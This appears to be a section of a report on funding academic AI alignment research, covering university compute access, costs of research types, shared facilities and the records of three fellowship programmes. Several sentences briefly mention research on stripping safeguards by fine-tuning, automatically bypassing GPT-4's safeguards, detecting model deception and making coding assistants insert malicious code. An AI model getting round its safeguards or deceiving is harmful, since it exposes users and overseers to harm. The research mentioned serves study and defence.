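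When a group already works on alignment, the funder wants it to expand its ongoing projects, and a lab-scale grant is well suited to that. The group doesn't need to change topic, so there is little risk that it will just relabel its existing work. But the funder needs to find out whether the group is short of money. A committed theorist with a secure salary might do much the same work without a fellowship, while one whose contract is about to end might otherwise leave the field.

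## What academics can study with the computing power they have

Most university researchers who experiment on AI models have a handful of GPUs, the processors that train and run those models. They can use these to examine a fairly large existing model or retrain a smaller one, but not to build anything close to a current commercial system. Their computing power therefore limits which alignment questions they can study, whatever kind of award pays their salary.

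### How much compute universities have

Academic labs built about 65% of the largest AI models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). "Largest" here means the top quarter of 650 notable models for computing power, compared with others of their time. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did.

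Academics adapted by studying models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a language model from Google, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing power they could use for a single project. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most respondents (85%) had no money to rent cloud computing and relied on their university's machines. Two-thirds rated those machines 3 out of 5 or lower, and one respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs.

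The study's sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were short of compute. But the study remains a standard reference. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on it for the number of GPUs academics have.

Later figures are similar. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and most used between one and eight.

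In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from papers at three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that gave both the type and number of GPUs, the median computing power rose nearly 14-fold, mainly because the chips improved. By 2025 the median equalled about four Nvidia A100s, which are data-centre GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers used nine or more GPUs.

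Both sets of papers include some by company researchers, so the typical academic may have slightly less computing power than these papers report. But papers tend to understate what their authors used. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their authors' own accounts. In 46% of cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out.

Access also depends on where a researcher works. Australian universities have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computing, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). CENIC, California's research and education network, pools over 1,000 GPUs that its members can use free of charge. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the best-funded US computer science departments rose sharply in the latest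 year, while spending at the poorest hardly changed. Two fellows with identical awards could therefore have access to very different amounts of computing power.

### What each kind of research costs

Alignment projects fall into five broad groups according to the compute they need. The cost estimates below assume about $1.85 per GPU per hour, based on Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The estimates are rough because short rentals usually cost more and prices have changed since 2024.

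| Type of research | Example | Main requirement | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Show when an AI system has no incentive to resist shutdown | A theorist's time | $20,000 for three months of a postdoc's stipend |
| Probing an open-weight model | Look for internal signs of deception in a model with 70 billion parameters | Two A100s | $620 a week |
| Fine-tuning | Test whether more training removes a model's safeguards | A few GPUs for a short time | A few hundred dollars |
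| Training from scratch | Train a model with 1 billion parameters on filtered text | Four A100s for 18 days | $3,200 per run |
| Studying an unreleased model | Look for hidden goals in a company's next model | The company's permission | No market price |

The cost of the proof assumes the Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral stipend of $80,000 a year. The other figures cover only compute.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers probe these models by recording their internal calculations as they run and sometimes changing them to see what happens. The main constraint is memory. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, which fits on two A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, or at least 11 A100s, which in practice means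 two eight-GPU machines, at about $5,000 a week. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents could not run a job across several machines, so they could not have loaded this model without compressing it.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can be cheap, though larger models and longer training cost more. One project on a cluster run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

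Training from scratch takes less computing power than many academics assume, at least for small models. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter research model, used 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on various academic machines, tried different ways of saving time and memory, and calculated how long Pythia-1B's full training run would take. On four A100s, it would take 18 days with the best settings and 41 days with the default settings.

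The $100K in the title of "$100K or 100 Days" refers to the cost of buying hardware. Four H100s, a newer chip, cost about $130,000 and could train Pythia-1B in eight days, while two desktop GPUs costing $4,000 would take 108 days. A researcher who rents or shares GPUs pays only for the time used. At $3,200 per run, a Future of Life Institute fellow could train three models of this kind with the $10,000 research fund.

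However, one run is rarely enough. Comparing filtered text with ordinary text, with three runs of each, would cost the fellow about $19,000. A single run of the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 77 days on eight A100s and cost about $27,000, and that model is still nearly 60 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

For typical projects, people cost more than GPUs. Respondents to Hao and colleagues' survey reported a median of four contributors and 123 days per project. Four people working full time at the $80,000 stipend would cost about $108,000 over that period, while renting four A100s throughout would cost $22,000. Contributors often have other projects, so the real gap is probably smaller. But a fellow who wants to do typical empirical work may be short of collaborators as well as GPUs.

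### Questions that four GPUs rule out

With four GPUs, researchers can study how existing models behave and how modest extra training changes them, but mostly not how a large model's behaviour develops during its original training. For example, they could test whether removing stories about rebellious AI from the training text makes a small model safer, but not whether the same is true of a model hundreds of times larger. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that papers on original training were the only group that used significantly more GPUs than others.

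Researchers also tend to study weaker models than they need to. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. Much better open-weight models became available during that time, so a lack of suitable models cannot be the whole explanation. The team suspects that the difficulty of running large models deterred researchers.

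Small models also have advantages. Experiments run faster, other people can repeat them, and earlier papers provide results to build on. These advantages matter less when the behaviour being studied appears only in capable models, as elaborate deception might.

More compute does not reliably lead to more influential papers. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and venue, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Academics can do well with modest hardware by choosing questions that suit it. But these figures cover only published papers, so they are little guide to the value of the questions academics had to avoid for lack of compute.

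Access is a bigger obstacle than money to studying companies' models. Commercial services usually let outsiders send text and read the reply, but not inspect the calculations in between. Outsiders may not be able to use unreleased models at all. A lab with a $5 million grant has much the same access as a doctoral student, although a well-known professor may get permission more easily.

### What shared facilities have changed

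The Center for AI Safety's cluster has 256 A100 GPUs, which the researchers it accepts can use for free with help from staff. By the end of 2024, it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the center's *AISN #45* (2024). One project was a lie detector for language models that asks unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Another found automatic ways to bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and similar systems.

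Renting that many GPUs would cost about $4.2 million a year, or $54,000 for each of the 77 papers. The cost per additional paper is higher, because some of the teams would have written their papers anyway, using other GPUs or running a smaller experiment.

The cluster has mostly served people who already had a lab. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, a form that is now closed, says places were primarily for professors because capacity was limited. By September 2025 the centre accepted new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. A student could still benefit through a supervisor but could not count on independent access.

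The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is much broader. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from government and industry. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026, NSF committed $35 million over five years to an operations centre that will run a permanent version. The money pays for coordination, a shared website and user support, while partner organisations provide the computers.

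NAIRR's aims include better interpretability and security, but alignment researchers share its resources with the rest of science. Of the five projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, one tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, and another helps researchers examine the inner workings of language models. The other three involve identifying farm pests, planning cancer treatment and testing how well AI systems untie knots. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public compute schemes favour work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety and the scrutiny of large models. The total number of NAIRR users does not show how much of that work it has supported.

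The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, lets researchers study the inner workings of large language models. Normally, each team has to load its own copy of a model, but NDIF keeps one copy running that many people can experiment on at once. A researcher writes code that specifies which internal values to read or change, and NDIF runs it on the shared model. Some experiments take a fraction of a second, so a team does not have to reserve a whole machine for days.

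The models available through NDIF include Llama 3.1 405B, and over 100 universities and labs are involved, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. NDIF lists 32 papers that have used its tools or computers. The service is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

NDIF has probably changed what a fellow can do more than the other two facilities have, because it removes most of the engineering as well as the cost of the GPUs. This mainly helps with probing, and researchers who want to train a large model from scratch still need a cluster to themselves for weeks.

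Established universities tend to benefit most from shared computers. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. This may partly reflect where computing researchers work, but it suggests that free access does not by itself close the gap between universities.

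### Whether theory still needs little compute

Theory has traditionally suited small research budgets, but AI models that can prove new results have complicated this.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many other results rested on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. Even for a million numbers, that is only about 1% fewer steps, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption.

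Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says this was an internal version of the model. The published method adapts an existing way of multiplying matrices to calculate only the entries needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. After receiving Claude's result, they simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

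The two computer scientists had known the problem well for years, so more time or freedom might not have led them to this result. They benefited from a model that Anthropic had not released, and a fellowship budget could not have bought access to it. But once the proof was public, other theorists could build on it without the model. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

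Alignment theory may benefit less from such models. 3SUM has an exact definition, and Lean can confirm that a proof about it is correct. An alignment theorist often has to decide first what to define, such as what it means for an AI system to accept correction from its users. Lean can check what follows from a definition, but not whether the definition captures what people care about. Theorists who start from an established framework, like the economists applying mechanism design to AI systems, may gain more than those still looking for one.

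Theorists still need few GPUs of their own, but they increasingly need good AI models. The cost of using publicly released models is manageable, and companies subsidize some access. Anthropic, for example, has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups (Lavinda, 2026, *After the Award*). If the best results come from unreleased models, theorists will depend on companies for access, much like researchers who want to study those models.

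AI agents now do part of empirical research. An agent that can write and debug code partly makes up for the engineer a fellow cannot hire, but it may also increase the need for GPUs. A fellow who ran one week-long probing experiment a month at $620 each would spend $7,440 a year. If agents let the fellow run ten a month, that would rise to $74,400. A lab with its own cluster could test the extra ideas straight away, while the fellow would have to choose among them. The gap in compute between fellows and labs could therefore matter more.

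### Granting compute separately

A funder can give a fellow compute without giving a lab-scale grant, and many organisations already offer compute or model access separately. The ten schemes in Lavinda's study include credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for outside researchers, a University of Toronto award for using Claude, and Google cloud credits from Stanford. The Alignment Project offered compute alongside its grants.

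Sharing makes this affordable. If 25 fellows each needed four A100s for 60 days a year, three eight-GPU machines could supply the 6,000 GPU-days and stand idle nearly a third of the time. At just under $200,000 each, the machines would cost about $600,000, or $24,000 per fellow. Paying an engineer $200,000 a year to run them would add $1 million over five years. The total, before electricity, would be $64,000 per fellow, about 30% of the $216,000 that a full Open Philanthropy fellowship cost.

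A shared pool would also let one fellow use all 24 GPUs for a short time, which an individual allowance of $64,000 might not cover. But fellows are likely to want the machines at the same time, because those in the same field tend to have the same conference deadlines. These deadlines already lengthen the queues at universities.

Existing schemes are often too uncertain for fellows to plan several years of work. Six of the ten schemes in Lavinda's study did not state how long access would last. NSF's current award for the programme that allocates time on its national computers is due to end in 2027. A fellow who begins a five-year doctorate with free credits may have to change topic when the credits run out, even though the stipend continues.

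Universities can also delay access. Lavinda won a workspace with 25 seats for an AI model, but the university required approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, the university had sent an automated ticket but no substantive reply. This is one person's experience, and the university may have answered later. Still, a large lab is more likely to have an administrator who can follow up on such requests, or an existing agreement that makes them unnecessary.

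A fellow with enough GPUs would still lack a lab's colleagues and engineers. The Center for AI Safety's support staff and NDIF's software show that an outside facility can provide some of this help. A professor's contacts at an AI company are harder to replace, and a researcher may need them to get access to an unreleased model.

It is also uncertain how many fellows would change their research if they had more compute. Most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey wanted to run more expensive experiments, but these academics already used GPUs. Fellows who prefer theory would leave the GPUs unused. A funder could therefore keep compute in a shared pool instead of dividing it equally, and see which fellows ask for it.

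## What holders of multi-year AI fellowships went on to do

Three programmes have given AI researchers multi-year personal awards: the Open Phil AI Fellowship, the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships, and Schmidt Sciences' AI2050. Some of their fellows now run university groups or nonprofits that work on safety, while others study drug discovery or sell language models. None of the programmes has a comparison group, so their records are better evidence of whom the funders picked than of the effect of the funding.

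### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy named 41 doctoral students in machine learning as fellows, in five classes, between 2018 and 2022. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's grants database, except for the higher 2021 figure.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Applicants per place | Funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | 26 | $1.245 million |
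| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | 22 | $2.325 million |
| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | 38 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 79 | $1 million or $1.3 million |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | – | $1.84 million |

The funder published conflicting totals for two of the classes. For 2018, an Open Philanthropy notice on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, gives $1.135 million instead of $1.245 million. The lower figure was probably an early estimate, since the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* gives a total of about $1.1 million. For 2021, Open Philanthropy reports $1 million for four fellows but profiles five, while Good Ventures gives $1.3 million for five. The amounts per fellow are similar, at $250,000 and $260,000, so Open Philanthropy probably added a fifth student without updating the total.

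Depending on which figures are right, the programme cost between $8.6 million and $9 million, or roughly $215,000 per fellow. The total is less than two of the $5 million grants that Schmidt Sciences offers to labs.

According to GradFund, Rutgers University's guide to student funding, fellows received a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year, plus tuition and fees, through the fifth year of their doctorate. At the prices in the previous section, $50,000 of research money over five years would pay for about 15 training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model if none of it went to travel.

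Many fellows were partway through their doctorates when they won, so they probably received less than five years of support. Adam Gleave, in the 2022 class, was already a fifth-year student, so the fellowship cannot have had much influence on the topic of his nearly finished thesis. In its 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy also welcomed students who already had other funding. The fellowship might free these students from relying on a supervisor's grant, but they would have been doing research anyway.

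The early classes had unusually strong records for students. Of the 15 fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019, four had already won best paper awards at leading machine learning conferences. One of them, Noam Brown, had helped create Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Another, Chris Maddison, was a founding member of the project that produced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model predicts this pattern, because a funder that commits its money for years has reason to avoid unproven people.

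### What the fellows studied

The next table lists each fellow's research interests when Open Philanthropy announced the award. The last column is a judgement based on their short profiles. "Mixed" covers fellows who planned both theoretical and empirical work and those whose profiles leave the balance unclear.

| Class | Fellow | Research interests | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Mixed |
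| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Tools for inference and optimisation | Mixed |
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn safely, with guarantees | Mixed |
| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | Models of how people learn language | Mixed |
| 2018 | Michael Janner | Human-like flexible problem-solving | Empirical |
| 2018 | Noam Brown | Game theory for strategic AI | Mixed |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Explaining the internals of neural networks | Empirical |
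| 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Scaling up neural networks | Empirical |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas | Robust learning and its principles | Mixed |
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo | Provable methods for reliable behaviour | Mixed |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu | Theoretical foundations of reliable learning | Theory |
| 2019 | Max Simchowitz | Learning and decisions over time | Theory |
| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri | Conceptual reasoning and interpretability | Empirical |
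| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti | Agents that understand language and collaborate | Empirical |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Learning preferences from imperfect human behaviour | Mixed |
| 2020 | Alex Tamkin | Learning general-purpose representations | Empirical |
| 2020 | Clare Lyle | Theory of how models generalise | Theory |
| 2020 | Cody Coleman | Cheaper training and benchmarks | Empirical |
| 2020 | Dami Choi | Faster, more reliable training | Empirical |
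| 2020 | Dan Hendrycks | Robustness and tests of human values | Empirical |
| 2020 | Ethan Perez | Answering questions that people cannot | Empirical |
| 2020 | Frances Ding | Reliability in changing environments | Mixed |
| 2020 | Leqi Liu | Inferring preferences, using social science | Mixed |
| 2020 | Peter Henderson | Robust decisions, evaluation and law | Empirical |
| 2020 | Stanislav Fort | Science of deep learning, uses in physics | Mixed |
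| 2021 | Collin Burns | Controlling and interpreting models with language | Empirical |
| 2021 | Jared Quincy Davis | Learning the dynamics of complex systems | Empirical |
| 2021 | Jesse Mu | Language as an aid to interpretability | Empirical |
| 2021 | Meena Jagadeesan | Theory of incentives in learning systems | Theory |
| 2021 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | Inferring human goals and values | Mixed |
| 2022 | Adam Gleave | Adversarial attacks and learned rewards | Empirical |
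| 2022 | Cassidy Laidlaw | Uncertainty in learning human values | Mixed |
| 2022 | Cynthia Chen | Alignment where mistakes are costly | Mixed |
| 2022 | Daniel Kunin | Physics-style theory of training | Theory |
| 2022 | Erik Jenner | Alignment methods for very powerful AI | Mixed |
| 2022 | Johannes Treutlein | Objectives that hold up in new situations | Mixed |
| 2022 | Lauro Langosco | Alignment and the science of deep learning | Mixed |
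| 2022 | Maksym Andriushchenko | Robustness to adversarial inputs | Empirical |
| 2022 | Qian Huang | Making machine reasoning more like human reasoning | Empirical |
| 2022 | Usman Anwar | Communicating human preferences to agents | Mixed |
| 2022 | Zhijing Jin | Causality for robust language models | Empirical |

On this count, five fellows planned mainly theory, 18 planned mainly empirical work and 18 planned a mix. These figures do not test the economic models' prediction that long fellowships would favour theory, because they describe what the fellows wanted to do before the money could affect them. They do show that a funder can offer individuals wide freedom and still end up with few theorists if it recruits from machine learning departments.

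Some of these topics needed far more computing power than the fellowship could pay for. Gomez, who wanted to scale individual networks towards trillions of parameters, was a student researcher at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI labs. Maddison worked at DeepMind during his doctorate, and Ethan Perez had a supervisor at Facebook's AI lab. For fellows with such connections, the award's research budget is a poor guide to the experiments they could run.

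The fellows' stated interests moved towards alignment over time. Only three of the 30 profiles from the first four classes use any form of the word "align", compared with seven of 11 in the 2022 class. Part of the increase comes from five students whom Open Philanthropy funded jointly with the Future of Life Institute, which requires safety research, but three of the other six used the word too. The word had also become more fashionable, and counting it is a crude measure. The count leaves out Gleave, who studied how AI systems learn human values, and includes Huang, who wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning.

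Of the 41 fellows, 12 were at, or about to join, the University of California, Berkeley, and 11 were at Stanford. Moritz Hardt, a Berkeley professor, supervised four of them. This concentration made the group less varied, because students who share a supervisor are likely to share some interests.

### Later careers

Three of the fellows now lead academic research groups, and their paths have diverged widely. Maddison, an assistant professor at Toronto, won an AI2050 award in 2026 for potentially valuable work outside alignment research. The award is for developing AI methods that can learn from the limited data available in drug discovery, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*.

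Maksym Andriushchenko, who studied robustness as a student, has stayed closer to safety. He leads a group in Tübingen and won an AI2050 fellowship in 2026 to study how to measure what AI systems can do and the risks they pose, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

Zhijing Jin, a joint fellow of Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, is another assistant professor at Toronto. The Future of Life Institute credits her lab with 11 papers on AI safety. In one, the researchers tested whether a society of AI agents could learn to share a resource without exhausting it. In another, they examined how further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

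Other fellows started organisations. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which runs the free computing cluster described in the previous section. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which now funds other researchers. Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses.

Counting only the fellows' own papers would miss most of what the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, which fellows co-founded, have done for other researchers. But those fellows were already working on safety when Open Philanthropy chose them, and Gleave had almost finished his doctorate. The fellowship may have given them contacts, time or confidence, or they may have done much the same without it.

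These six careers are also not typical of fellows as a whole. Fellows who win further awards or found organisations are easier to notice than those who take ordinary research jobs or leave the field, so a history based on well-known fellows makes a programme look better than it was.

### The dispute over relevance

In a detailed annual review of AI safety organisations at the end of 2020, the reviewer looked at what the seven fellows in the 2018 class had published. Judging by the abstracts of papers listed on their websites, over half of them (at least four) had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020, and only one had co-authored a paper that the reviewer considered highly relevant. The reviewer had heard that Open Philanthropy deliberately kept the fellowship broader than safety and partly meant it to build a community, but still did not understand what it was for.

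One of the 2020 fellows replied that this standard of relevance was too narrow. The fellow had written about a dozen papers motivated by safety, on problems that appeared in two well-known research agendas, one of them Open Philanthropy's. The papers dealt with deep learning rather than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and did not resemble the technical work that safety researchers usually shared on the forums where the review appeared. The fellow thought this might explain why a reader there would overlook them, but accepted that only some of the programme's members worked on safety.

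The reviewer replied that the count covered only the 2018 class, because newer students needed time to get established, and that the same review had praised one of this fellow's papers. The objection therefore leaves the 2018 result unchanged, but it shows that the result depends on how safety research is defined. A broad definition would include most work on robustness.

However, a broader definition might not have changed the 2018 result much. Three of the seven profiles describe work with a fairly clear link to safety: Raghunathan on hostile inputs, Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely, and Fong on the internals of neural networks. The other four concern human language learning, tools for inference, flexible problem-solving and strategic games. If all seven fellows had continued with their existing interests, over half would have had no safety papers, which matches the reviewer's finding.

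Another critic similarly argued that Open Philanthropy gave a lot of weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications and very little to the relevance of their work. Excellent researchers in unrelated areas would then tend to take the money without changing their research much. Myers's estimates support this, since he found that it takes a great deal of money to draw biomedical scientists away from familiar topics. Students may be easier to persuade to change topics, but many of these students had already chosen a supervisor and a subject.

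An Open Philanthropy staff member defended the fellowship as a community that would take years to build, not just a set of individual scholarships. The same person said elsewhere that most of the fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. On this view, the fellowship should not be judged by its first two years of papers. Open Philanthropy had said in 2018 that it wanted to create a culture of "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

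The staff member was right that two years is short. The Howard Hughes investigators took four to five years to pull ahead, and they already had labs. The argument about community is harder to assess. The critic replied that a community's influence on research would still depend on its members' interests. That seems right for the first few years, but a fellow who does no safety work could later supervise a student who does, or help a colleague get a job.

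There are some signs of such a network. When Dami Choi won a fellowship in 2020, one of her two supervisors was Maddison, from the 2018 class. Hendrycks, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan all shared a supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. But those supervisors would have connected the students anyway. Better evidence would be joint papers by fellows from different universities who had not worked together before the award.

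### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute set a much stricter test of relevance. Its fellowships, named after their original donor, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, fund research on "AI existential safety". This means work on how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, or on technical ways to make such a catastrophe very unlikely. Preventing crashes by self-driving cars does not qualify, and neither does making AI systems more capable in general, unless the work is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Interpretability research counts if it helps predict whether an AI system could behave catastrophically in a new situation.

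Almost 100 people applied for the first round, and a panel of 25 academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoc, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Later classes were smaller.

| Class | Doctoral fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Usman Anwar, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Johannes Treutlein | Nisan Stiennon |
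| 2023 | Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin | Peter S. Park |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma | Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Nandi Schoots |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain, Jared Moore | None |

Five of the 2022 students (Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein) also belong to that year's Open Philanthropy class. They were doctoral students, although Open Philanthropy calls them postdoctoral fellows. The two programmes supported 55 people, counting these five once.

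The first postdoctoral award lasted three years, but unlike with the doctoral awards, the institute renewed it annually on the basis of satisfactory progress reports. Like Schmidt Sciences' yearly instalments, this could make a slow theoretical project riskier. The first postdoc, Stiennon, was nevertheless a theorist, who worked at a Berkeley research centre on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

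Most of the 2022 doctoral fellows had more practical interests. According to Jones, these interests included making AI interpretable, detecting unusual inputs and teaching systems to learn by trial and error without doing harm. Jenner and Treutlein also had theoretical interests. Before his doctorate, Jenner worked on the mathematical structure of reward functions, the formulas that specify what an AI system should aim for.

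The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results of its doctoral programme. Eleven come from Jin's lab, and all 11 involve experiments on language models or analysis of their inner workings. Of the other four, two present ways to make language models misbehave, one surveys alignment research, and one examines the limits of training AI systems with human feedback. None of the papers is pure theory, but this is weak evidence about the fellows' work because the list names papers by only five of the 15 doctoral fellows, and a lab that keeps a list of its own publications can easily supply many. The institute lists no results for the four postdocs in its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

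The paper on human feedback offers some support for the argument about community. Three fellows from the 2022 class helped write it: Casper at MIT, Chen at ETH Zurich and Anwar at Cambridge. It appeared in 2023, about a year after their awards. They may have met through the fellowship, but people with such similar interests could also have met in other ways.

The institute's strict definition seems to have screened out unrelated research. All eight research plans from the first doctoral class bear on alignment, robustness or the social effects of AI, whereas at least four of the seven in Open Philanthropy's first class had no obvious connection to safety. But a student with an original idea outside the existing safety agendas would have had to explain its relevance before starting, while Open Philanthropy asked only for an interest in AI's long-term effects. The institute also required its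 fellows to accept a financial penalty if they soon joined certain AI companies, which may have put off some strong applicants.

### AI2050

AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, supports people further along in their careers. Its early-career fellowships go to postdocs and untenured professors, and its senior fellowships go to researchers with established reputations. The programme began in 2022 and had 99 fellows by 2025, according to Harvard SEAS's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early-Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber*.

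| Cohort | Early-career fellows | Senior fellows | Total funding | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 5 | Up to $12 million | $480,000 |
| 2025 | 21 | 7 | Over $18 million | $643,000 |
| 2026 | 22 | 6 | Up to $16 million | $571,000 |

These totals are maximums, so fellows may receive less. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, said only that the 2025 fellows were "eligible to receive" the money. Fellows can also get extra funding for joint projects, and the 2026 cohort may receive additional money for computing, according to *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026). An early-career fellow who already has a university post and some students could therefore run experiments that an Open Phil fellow could not.

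Alignment is only one of AI2050's subjects, and four of the five senior fellows in the 2024 cohort illustrate the range (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). David Autor, an economist at MIT, studied how AI will affect jobs and incomes. Carla Gomes of Cornell worked on AI for scientific discovery, and Michael Wooldridge worked on AI agents that cooperate to achieve goals. Yejin Choi of Stanford developed ways for AI to reflect the values of different groups of people, which is close to alignment.

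Roger Grosse of Toronto had the clearest alignment project. An AI system that does something dangerous once in a million uses would probably pass a few thousand tests, so Grosse looked for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of such behaviour. This requires theory to prove that the limit holds and experiments to show that the method works on real models.

The 2026 cohort is just as varied. Eight of its projects are described below, with a judgement about whether each is mainly about safety.

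| Fellow | Project | Mainly safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Bach | Auditing whether evidence supports an AI system's actions | Yes |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | AI that learns cause and effect by acting and experimenting | No |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Preventing AI agents from trusting one another too much | Yes |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Measuring AI capabilities and risks | Yes |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Steering robots away from unsafe behaviour | Yes |
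| Daniel Fried | Letting AI agents verify one another's commitments | Yes |
| Akari Asai | AI agents that help with scientific research | No |
| Chris Maddison | Drug discovery with scarce data | No |

Five of the eight projects are mainly about safety, but this proportion is not a reliable estimate for all 28 fellows because the projects come from only a few institutions. Both 2025 projects at Harvard, for example, concern more efficient AI models for science. Some classifications are also arguable. Bajcsy's methods would help robots predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help, which matches the usual aims of alignment. The Future of Life Institute's definition might still exclude them, as it excludes collisions between self-driving cars.

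A breakdown of AI2050's budget by subject would be more useful to an alignment funder than the total. If half of the 2026 money went to safety, that would be at most $8 million over three years, about what Open Philanthropy spent on all five classes of its fellows. It would go to around 14 people, most of whom already had research groups.

Steinhardt is the best-known AI2050 fellow to have moved into a safety organisation. After his early-career fellowship, he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. He was already supervising Hendrycks's research on AI safety by 2020, two years before AI2050 existed, so the award did not bring him into the field, though it might have helped him develop ideas that later went into Transluce.

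Awards also accumulate among AI2050 fellows. Maddison and Andriushchenko both held Open Phil fellowships first, and Schölkopf was one of Jin's doctoral supervisors. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) lists five of the 2026 fellows as MIT faculty, and another three are at Carnegie Mellon. If a researcher has held two fellowships and a university post, a funder cannot tell from their work which of the three made the difference.

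### What a record without a comparison group can show

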